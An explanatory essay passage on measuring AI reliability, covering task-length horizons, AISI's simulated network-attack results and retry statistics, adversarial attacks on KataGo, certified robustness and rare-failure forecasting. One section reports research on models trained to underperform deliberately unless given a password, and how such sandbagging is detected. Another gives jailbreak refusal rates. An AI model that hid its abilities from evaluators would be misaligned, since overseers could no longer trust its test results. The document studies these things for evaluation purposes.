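METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole suite, where 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. The figure would be about 60% if each run succeeded independently with the probability given by the fitted curve.

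So a 50% horizon reflects which tasks a model can do more than how often it succeeds at any one of them. A user who learns which kinds of task the model handles can rely on it for some tasks much longer than its 80% horizon.

The mixture also makes the 80% horizon ambiguous. It could mean the task length at which a model's average success rate is 80%, as METR defines it, or the length at which the model has an 80% chance of completing a task of typical difficulty. A few very hard tasks lower the average without changing the model's chance on a typical task. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which letting tasks of the same length differ in difficulty changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

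### Two alternatives

One alternative replaces the fixed percentage with human performance. It asks for the length of task up to which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers, which is where the two success curves cross. With log₂ t for the number of doublings from one minute, the fitted log-odds of success are roughly

humans: 2.55 − 0.39 log₂ t
GPT-5: 4.1 − 0.58 log₂ t.

GPT-5's success rate starts higher than the testers' but falls faster as tasks get longer. With unrounded values, the curves cross at 269 minutes, so GPT-5 was more reliable than the testers on tasks of up to about four and a half hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon. This measure doesn't penalise a model for failing at tasks that people usually fail at too.

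But when the two curves have similar slopes, small changes in the data can move the crossing point enormously. Opus 4.5's slope was almost the same as the humans', and its curve crossed theirs at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The human curve gives people a 22% chance of success on 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated testers had succeeded on half of those tasks, the crossing point would have fallen to 36 minutes. This measure therefore depends even more than METR's on the quality of the human data.

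The other alternative replaces human time with several kinds of difficulty. In 2025, Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". It rates test questions on 18 scales, including how much logical reasoning a question needs, how much specialist knowledge it needs, and how hard its answer is to guess. A language model assigns the ratings by following written rules. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, so each model gets a profile instead of a single number. Researchers can also use the ratings to predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly.

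Such a profile can handle work for which human time is a misleading measure of difficulty. Ord mentions simple spatial puzzles, which people solve quickly and AI models may not, and long routine calculations, for which the reverse is true. But a level on a reasoning scale means less to most people than a number of hours, and the ability estimates depend on how well the language model rates the questions. ADeLe also uses the 50% convention. Its roughly 16,000 questions, taken from existing benchmarks, provide far more data than METR's 228 tasks, but most of them call for a single response and are not jobs that take a person hours.

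## Simulated network attacks: when three successes in ten are enough

A model that breaks into computer networks in only a minority of its attempts could still do serious damage. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests leading models, had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview try to attack a simulated company network ten times, and it succeeded three times. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access.

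### The results

AISI calls a simulated network of this kind a *cyber range*. The one it used in April, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps and ends with the theft of data from a protected database. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model starts inside the network without any passwords and gets no human help. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and it completed an average of 22 steps over its ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

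In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview also solved a second range, Cooling Tower. It reported three successes in ten attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* had earlier reported two, based on AISI's first results. In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the model completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts.

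AISI also spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

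| Range | Model | Successes | 95% interval for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
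| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The standard-error formula is unreliable for so few runs, so these intervals come from an exact calculation. For three successes in ten, the lower limit is the p at which three or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the p at which three or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

### Is the newer version better?

AISI describes the newer Mythos Preview as stronger, and uses it to argue that capability can jump without a new model release. The increase from three successes to six is weak evidence of such a jump. The two intervals overlap between 26% and 65%, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, so it's better to compare the results directly. The two versions had nine successes in 20 runs between them. If both had the same probability of success, those nine would split at least as unevenly as six to three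 about 37% of the time.

The newer version's three successes on Cooling Tower also suggest improvement, because the April version never solved that range. But if the April version also had ten attempts and the two versions were equally capable, all three successes would fall to the same version 21% of the time. If the true success rates on The Last Ones were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant difference.

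Counting steps gives more information about each run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), for example, groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and scores each run by how many it reaches. Before April, no model had finished The Last Ones, so a count of complete successes would have given Opus 4.6 the same score as models that barely got started, even though it completed 16 steps on average. But an attack that stops at step 31 hasn't taken the data, so partial scores are better as an early warning than as a measure of success.

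### Why an attacker can use a 30% success rate

An assistant that handled only three refunds in ten correctly would be useless, because each failure harms a customer. In AISI's test, a failed attack uses up only the attacker's tokens and time. The attacker can also easily tell whether an attempt worked by checking whether it obtained the data. Under these conditions, the right measure is the chance of at least one success in k runs. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, nine independent attempts give a 96% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁹).

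The wide interval matters much less here than it would for an assistant. If Mythos Preview's true success rate were 65%, an attacker would need three tries for a 96% chance of at least one success. If it were 7%, the attacker would need about 45. Either number of tries is feasible for an attacker, but a company choosing an assistant would consider one that succeeds 7% of the time a completely different product from one that succeeds 65% of the time.

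The asymmetry depends on being able to retry and to check the results, and some useful work allows both. A defender who searches software for security flaws can also discard the failures and keep the one success. But a defender who has to keep intruders out is in the same position as the help desk, because a 70% chance of stopping each attack gives only about a 4% chance of stopping nine in a row.

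Ten runs on The Last Ones estimate p for that network alone. Suppose a model could always break into 30% of company networks and never into the rest. Retrying against one company would be pointless, but one try at each of nine randomly chosen companies would succeed somewhere 96% of the time. A criminal who doesn't care which company he robs would do as well with this model as with one that had a 30% chance on every try at any network. Someone who wants the secrets of one particular company, and can try several times, would be more likely to get them with the second model.

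### When failures cost the attacker something

The Last Ones has no active defenders, and the model pays no penalty for setting off an alert. In a real company, a failed attempt may lead someone to lock the attacker out or repair the weakness he was using. Suppose this happens after a fraction d of failures, and the other failures change nothing. Each attempt then ends in success with probability p or in a lockout with probability (1 − p)d, so the chance of eventual success is

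p / (p + (1 − p)d).

Suppose an attacker succeeds on each attempt with probability p = 0.3 and keeps trying until he succeeds or is locked out. If each failure has a 10% chance of getting him locked out, he succeeds 81% of the time. That falls to 46% if the chance of lockout is 50%, and to 30% if defenders lock him out after any failure. Defenders may also interrupt an attempt before it finishes, which lowers p. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber-defence agency, expects attacks like those on Zero Energy to be detectable. But Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports his warning that detection helps only if defenders react in time.

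An attacker may also be able to use what he learns from a failed attempt to start the next one partway through. A success rate measured on independent runs from the beginning would then understate his chances.

The company that provides the model can also make retries harder. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests with prompts designed to get round its refusals, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each such request independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, 30 requests would give a 93% chance of at least one success. But OpenAI monitors for this kind of abuse and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk, so later requests may be less likely to succeed. Moonshot AI has released Kimi K3's weights, and people who run the model on their own computers don't face that monitoring.

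### Claims that a model cannot

It is much harder to show that a model can't carry out an attack. Ten failures in ten runs are consistent with a success rate as high as 26%, and at that rate a model given nine tries would succeed at least once 93% of the time.

The number of test runs needed depends on how many times an attacker can try. Suppose a government wants to keep the chance of any success in N attempts below 5%. Then the chance of success per attempt has to be below about 0.05/N, and by the rule of three, showing this takes about 60N runs without a success. That is 540 runs for an attacker with nine tries and 60,000 for one with 1,000. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens.

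In practice, a claim of inability has to rest partly on other evidence. A model that gets stuck on the first few steps in every run is probably further from success than one that reaches step 30. However, a single hard step could stop a model that could complete all the later ones. AISI says this may have happened on Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was little evidence about whether it could attack the industrial part.

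Claims that a model can't reliably do something sometimes go further than the test supports. AISI wrote in April that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, because it hadn't tested the model on any. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* summarised this as a finding that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks".

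A failure may also come from the set-up. AISI keeps a separate collection of shorter security tasks, on which it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare them over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within that limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. AISI says that the limit and the simple software it runs models in lead it to underestimate what they can do, so it includes these conditions in its estimates. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, in AISI's set-up and with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

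### Models that hide an ability

Elicitation also has to account for the possibility that a model has an ability but doesn't show it. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Anyone who tested these models without the password would have concluded that they lacked the ability. Further training on a few good examples was often enough to make them perform well without it.

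In December 2025, AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting models that underperform on purpose. Further training again restored the hidden performance. But it also improved some models that hadn't been underperforming on purpose, so a higher score after training didn't prove that a model had been.

If a little training produces the dangerous behaviour, it may not matter for a claim of inability whether the training reveals an old ability or teaches a new one, because someone who has the weights can do the same training. The amount of training does matter, because almost any model could learn the task with enough examples and computation. A tester therefore has to say how much effort the claim allows for. These experiments used models that researchers had deliberately trained to hide something, and a model that had learned to do so in some other way might be harder to expose.

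### How companies word their thresholds

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which abilities require extra precautions. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

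Neither condition includes a success rate. "Many" refers to the number of systems, so one success on each could be enough, no matter how many attempts it took. A single successful attack could meet the second condition, if "can" means that the model has done it once.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. This standard is different because it depends on the highest p that the evidence allows, which is still about 26% after ten straight failures. Taken literally, the phrase applies to every untested model. OpenAI used it because Astra had done well in early tests, and it strengthened its security before it had a final answer. That seems a sensible use of the standard, but without a stated p and number of runs, two companies could reach different conclusions from the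 same results.

By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. Its main evidence was that the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system, and built working attacks from them, in tests led by experts. OpenAI gave no success rate for these tests, so when it says the model "can" do this, it seems to mean that the model has done it.

The security company Irregular, which tested Astra with OpenAI, did report rates. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on an average of 59% of runs across ten long attack scenarios, and at least once on nine of them. On a harder set of 226 challenges involving real software and devices, it solved 86, but none in the most difficult group. Irregular also reports that Astra did not successfully attack any "fully hardened targets". OpenAI describes the browser and operating system in its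 own tests as hardened, so whether Astra is Critical depends on how much protection a target needs to count as hardened, as well as on p.

Other companies have defined some thresholds by how much a model helps a person. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Google DeepMind's framework that year had one for models that gave enough help with cyberattacks to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. These thresholds depend on how much the model raises a person's chance of success. A model that never finishes an attack alone could still raise it a lot by completing the steps a person finds hardest. AISI's range results don't measure this increase, because no human attacker took part.

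### Does a low bar exaggerate the danger?

One objection is that success in a simulation, however frequent, is weak evidence about real attacks. Clarke's *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers* reports that in April the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, didn't yet consider AI a national security threat, because the new models were "not finding new attacks". Even Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-defended company. It had automated protection but no security team, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also gave the models more access than AISI intended. The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public versions. Haigh warned against reading the results as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization", which would require a high p against every such target.

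According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI replies that its results are "a floor, not a ceiling", since larger budgets, better surrounding software or a human guide could improve them. Many real networks are also less secure than the simulated one, as Haigh himself said, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. An attack also doesn't have to be new to do harm. In November, Horne still held that AI had not invented new ways of attacking, but he warned that it could exploit long-tolerated weaknesses "at a scale and pace that was once unimaginable", as quoted in Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*.

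The objection is strong against forecasts of how much damage a model will do, but weaker against a low success threshold, because retries would be just as useful to an attacker on a harder, more realistic network. Waiting for a higher success rate would also leave little time to prepare. In under eight months, AISI's test results went from three successes in ten on a weakly defended network to 12 in 12 on a much better protected one. AISI has also found that recent open-weight models match the security skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, and nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

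Acting early also has drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it expected the new safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including by people defending their own networks. Better tests could reduce unnecessary restrictions. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI plans a version of Zero Energy with two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Starting outside would show how often a model can get in without help, which the first version did not measure because it was misconfigured.

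## Go programs: strong on average, beaten in the worst case

An opponent who can choose a system's inputs can beat it by finding just one kind of input on which it fails. KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go, shows how badly a strong system can do against such an opponent. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead along promising sequences of moves. Search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions examined per move.

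### An opponent that beats only KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights. The adversary played the copy repeatedly, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

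The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search. The researchers added a rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary, which found a more serious weakness.

The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captures the whole ring. KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. A person can easily avoid the loss by capturing the stones inside the ring first. More search helps KataGo but does not fully protect it from the attack.

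| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it uses 4,096 visits per move. With 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end home hardware.

Amateurs can beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher even won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

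KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. KataGo's developer offers an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on the problem. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, and what the network learns from ordinary fights between large groups doesn't carry over to them. There are also a huge number of possible rings, which differ in size, in the space they enclose and in the state of the groups around them. An adversary that finds one weakness gains little by searching for others.

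### Three attempts at a repair

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) expected Go to be a favourable case for defence because the program is far better than people, its opponent can only make legal moves, and beginners can learn to avoid the trap. They tested three defences.

KataGo's developers had already begun the first. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its practice games from hand-written positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting versions defended well against the original adversary.

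For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest adversary. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries but had become worse at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the version it started from.

The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which evaluates the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it played at the level of top humans when given enough search.

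The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Adversary's training computation, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | not given | 78% | 467% |

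The last percentage is high mainly because the transformer had little training and the total includes the original adversary's training.

All of these adversaries used rings. Another adversary found a new attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating a position. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits, though more search helped KataGo more against this attack than against the ring attacks.

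The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary beat the nine-round version 81% of the time at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so Tseng and colleagues think a faster way to find varied attacks might eventually produce a robust program.

No such program seems to have appeared yet. KataGo's *Extra Networks* mentions that work on particular blind spots was continuing through 2025, and that Go networks in general were still weak at very large groups and races to capture. In July 2026, KataGo's developers released their first official support for transformer networks, which they describe as stronger and more efficient than earlier ones, and planned to move the main training run to them. Tseng and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that changing the network alone will remove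 the weakness.

### Is KataGo superhuman?

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes him as saying he chose the handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". He lost the first game and won the other two. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he said afterwards he couldn't claim to beat KataGo consistently even with two stones. Two wins in three games support his caution, since they are compatible with any probability of winning from about 9% to 99%.

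So the best human player needed a head start of two stones in 2026, while a researcher using the ring attack had beaten an earlier KataGo after giving it nine. Whether KataGo is superhuman depends on which opponents count. For an opponent x, let p(x) be KataGo's chance of winning. An average-case claim weights each opponent by how often it comes up, w(x), and a worst-case claim takes the lowest chance over a stated set S:

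average case = sum of w(x)·p(x) over all x in S

worst case = minimum of p(x) over all x in S.

(If S is infinite and p(x) has no lowest value on S, the greatest lower bound replaces the minimum.) A *worst-case guarantee* at level r means that p(x) is at least r for every x in S. The complexity class BPP uses this standard, with r = 2/3 and every possible input in S.

The average hardly changes when S gains one rare opponent, but the minimum can collapse. For the 2022 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits, the approximate figures are:

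| Opponents in S | KataGo's lowest chance of winning |
|---|---|
| People who play ordinary Go | Close to 100% |
| The same people and a copy of KataGo | 50% |
| The same, plus Wang and colleagues' adversary | 3% |
| Every possible program | Close to 0% |

The title of the post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reflects the worst-case view, but comparing players' lowest chances of winning doesn't quite support it. If the set of opponents S contains both KataGo and the adversary, Shin's lowest chance of winning an even game is also close to zero, because he would lose to KataGo. KataGo is odd because it loses games that an amateur would win.

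Tseng and colleagues call a program *human-robust* against a set of opponents if there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently do much better. An all-knowing observer picks the moment, so the person's ability to spot it doesn't affect the result. None of the defended programs met this standard against opponents that someone could train with a reasonable amount of compute.

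Even this definition needs to specify a set of opponents. Tseng and colleagues imagine an opponent that plays far better than the program but resigns as soon as it detects a person. Every program would fail against it, so no program could be human-robust against all opponents.

They also propose measuring how much computation it takes to train an opponent that wins a given share of games. For a 50% share, this is at most the computation used to train the program itself, since a copy wins half the time. With this measure, choosing S means setting a limit on the computation used to train the opponent. Researchers can only find upper limits on the measure, because someone may later find an attack that needs less computation.

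KataGo plays better than any person against opponents who are trying to play well, but it doesn't reliably beat some opponents that a person could beat.

### A guarantee for image classifiers

Testing can show that a worst case is bad, but failing to find an attack doesn't show that none exists. A guarantee needs a proof covering every input in the set. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives one for image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. An attacker can often make a classifier answer wrongly by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice.

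Their method works with any classifier that copes well with random noise:

1. Make many copies of the picture, and add random noise to every colour value of every pixel. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and return the most common answer.
3. From the votes, calculate a lower limit, p, on the probability that a noisy copy gets that answer.

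If p is above 1/2, the most common answer stays the same for every picture within a distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of the original. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so R is about 1.16.

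The proof works because noise blurs the difference between two similar pictures. If an attacker changes the picture by a distance r, the probability of the original answer can't fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

In the example, this lower limit is 91% at a distance of 0.5 and 63% at a distance of 1. It falls to 50% at 1.16, where another answer could tie. The argument holds for any classifier. Because the user generates the noise, the draws are independent, like the random bases in a primality test.

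The user still has to estimate p. By the rule of three, if about 300 noisy copies all get the same answer, the user can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.99. Doubling R without changing σ would take about 1.8 million copies that all get the same answer. A larger σ also increases R, but it makes the pictures harder to recognise.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a distance of 0.5. This means that for 49% of the test pictures, the classifier was right and no change up to that size could make it wrong.

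A distance of 1.16 is a very small change to a picture. Turning one black pixel white changes three colour values from 0 to 1, a distance of √3, or about 1.73. If a change of 1.16 is spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each colour value shifts by less than one of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. Rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the object usually changes it by much more. The guarantee is also only that the answer stays the same, so a classifier may be certified even when it mislabels a cat as a dog.

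In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised the 49% to 71% by using another model to remove the noise before classifying each copy. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions of the method that cover regions of other shapes, along with negative results about it. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues that such guarantees don't make a deployed model secure. An attacker can look for a route that the defence doesn't cover.

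Certificates also exist for text, for narrow sets of changes. In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues considered attackers who add up to d tokens to the end of a harmful request to get it past a filter. Their method removes the last token, then the last two, up to the last d, and runs the filter on every version. One of those versions is the original request, so if the filter catches the original, the added tokens can't hide it. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the request.

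### Rewording a question

A user can word the same question in countless ways, and no proof covers them all, so researchers test a list of wordings and report the spread or the lowest score. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, and found differences of up to 76 percentage points in one Llama 2 model's accuracy. Bowen Cao and colleagues (2024) compared the best and worst of several rewordings of each request. The largest Llama 2 chat model scored 9% with the worst wordings, 45 points lower than with the best. These models are old, but Rabanser and colleagues found that many of the 2024–26 models they tested were still sensitive to rewording.

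The lowest of several measured scores tends to be lower than the true minimum. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success with each of ten wordings, and a tester runs each wording five times. There is about a 95% chance that at least one wording will score 60% or less. Testers should therefore pick out the worst wording in one set of runs and measure its success rate in another. That still gives the worst case only for the wordings they tested.

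### Failures too rare to see

A failure may also be too rare to appear in any affordable test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a formula for how this risk grows with use. If a share F of queries have a probability of harmful output no higher than τ, the chance that n independent queries include at least one above τ is

1 − Fⁿ.

Suppose one query in 10,000 has more than a 50% chance of producing a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 10% chance of including such a query. If users send 100,000 queries, they will almost certainly include one.

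In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues try to forecast these queries from a test that contains none of them. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, so testers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful text without waiting for the model to write it. They calculate this chance for each test query and look at how quickly queries become rarer as it rises. Their method assumes that this pattern is regular enough among the most dangerous queries to extend beyond the test.

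For example, suppose one query in ten has a probability above 10⁻¹² of producing the text, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁶. Halving the exponent makes such queries 100 times rarer. If the pattern continues, one query in 100,000 has a probability above 10⁻³, and one in 10 million has a probability above about 3%.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts in cases where no test query crossed a threshold but some later ones did, and report that the forecasts predicted the share of such queries well. A forecast based on a log-normal curve, a common choice for skewed data, greatly underestimated this share, which is very sensitive to small errors at the extreme end of the curve.

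Both calculations assume that users' queries resemble the test queries. Someone who searches for failures breaks this assumption. A forecast based on ordinary games of Go before 2022 would probably have put KataGo's risk of losing a large ring close to zero, but the adversary then caused that loss in nearly every game.

### When to demand the worst case

The argument for worst-case guarantees is that opponents look for failures and reuse the ones they find. After Wang and colleagues published their attack, other people used it to beat several other leading Go programs without repeating the compute-intensive training. KataGo's average strength did not indicate this vulnerability, and after each repair, researchers could still find successful attacks with a modest amount of further training.

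No human skill would pass an unrestricted worst-case test either. Grandmasters sometimes blunder, and doctors misread clear scans when they are tired. The comparison with KataGo may also make people look more reliable than they are. Wang and colleagues could play a fixed copy of KataGo as often as they liked, but nobody can play millions of games against Shin Jin-seo, who would also learn from them, so people may have blind spots that no opponent has had the chance to find. However, a person who loses a ring of stones will probably watch for rings in the next game, while a fixed copy of KataGo will fall for the same trick again. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest programs that keep learning while they are in use.

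How reliable a Go program needs to be depends on who chooses the inputs and what resources they have. A player who uses KataGo to review her games isn't trying to make it fail, so she mainly needs it to be accurate on average for positions like hers, along with a warning about large rings of stones. A website that offered cash prizes for beating KataGo would need a much stricter standard, because anyone who had learned the ring attack could win nearly every time.

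## Open problems in mathematics: what can be solved within a budget

An open problem in mathematics needs to be solved only once, and a proof checker can find a valid proof among any number of bad ones, so a model that rarely succeeds may still be worth running, depending on how much a success costs. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published a test with a fixed price limit.

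### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of mathematical problems. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered among the hardest and most interesting. One concerns sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which no two subsets have the same sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n whole numbers is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

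*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models one attempt at each conjecture. The models worked without human help and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. An attempt ended when the model succeeded, spent $300 or reached 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 resolved none.

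Epoch AI then ran Astra again with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across all attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total, Astra resolved five of the 68 problems. The table groups its successes by cost.

| Conjecture | Within $100 | Within $200 | Within $300 | At any budget tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 (distinct sums) | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
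| 548 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The results for the lower budgets are approximate, because Astra could see how much money it had left and might have worked differently with less. Still, whether Astra can disprove the conjecture about distinct sums clearly depends on the budget. It never did for $300, but it did once for $405 and once for $1,384.

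Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, about three each, and resolved none. Three failures are compatible with a success probability as high as 63%, so they are weak evidence about any one conjecture. Together, the 172 failures suggest an average success rate below 2%. This estimate is probably a little too low, because the group excludes the conjectures that Astra resolved.

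Announcements of AI results in mathematics rarely allow even this much analysis. In August 2026, OpenAI said that the tokens needed to find its solutions to ten open problems would cost roughly $2,000, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That figure leaves out the cost of any problems the model tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls AI's earlier research results "an existence proof", which seems right, because they show that a model has done something but not how often it would succeed or at what cost.

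With failures included, the average cost per solution on the benchmark is roughly $10,000 ($300 divided by a 3% success rate). That average is across all the conjectures on the list, and spending $10,000 on one chosen in advance would probably not solve it.

### A proof that cost millions

A week after Epoch AI's announcement, OpenAI reported a much larger effort. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wondered whether the speed of a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution.

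OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that an unreleased model found a case in which solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations break down. About 10,000 copies of the model worked in parallel, exchanging 2.7 million messages and writing about 130 billion tokens. They had a proof 88 hours after the first copies started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize it in Lean.

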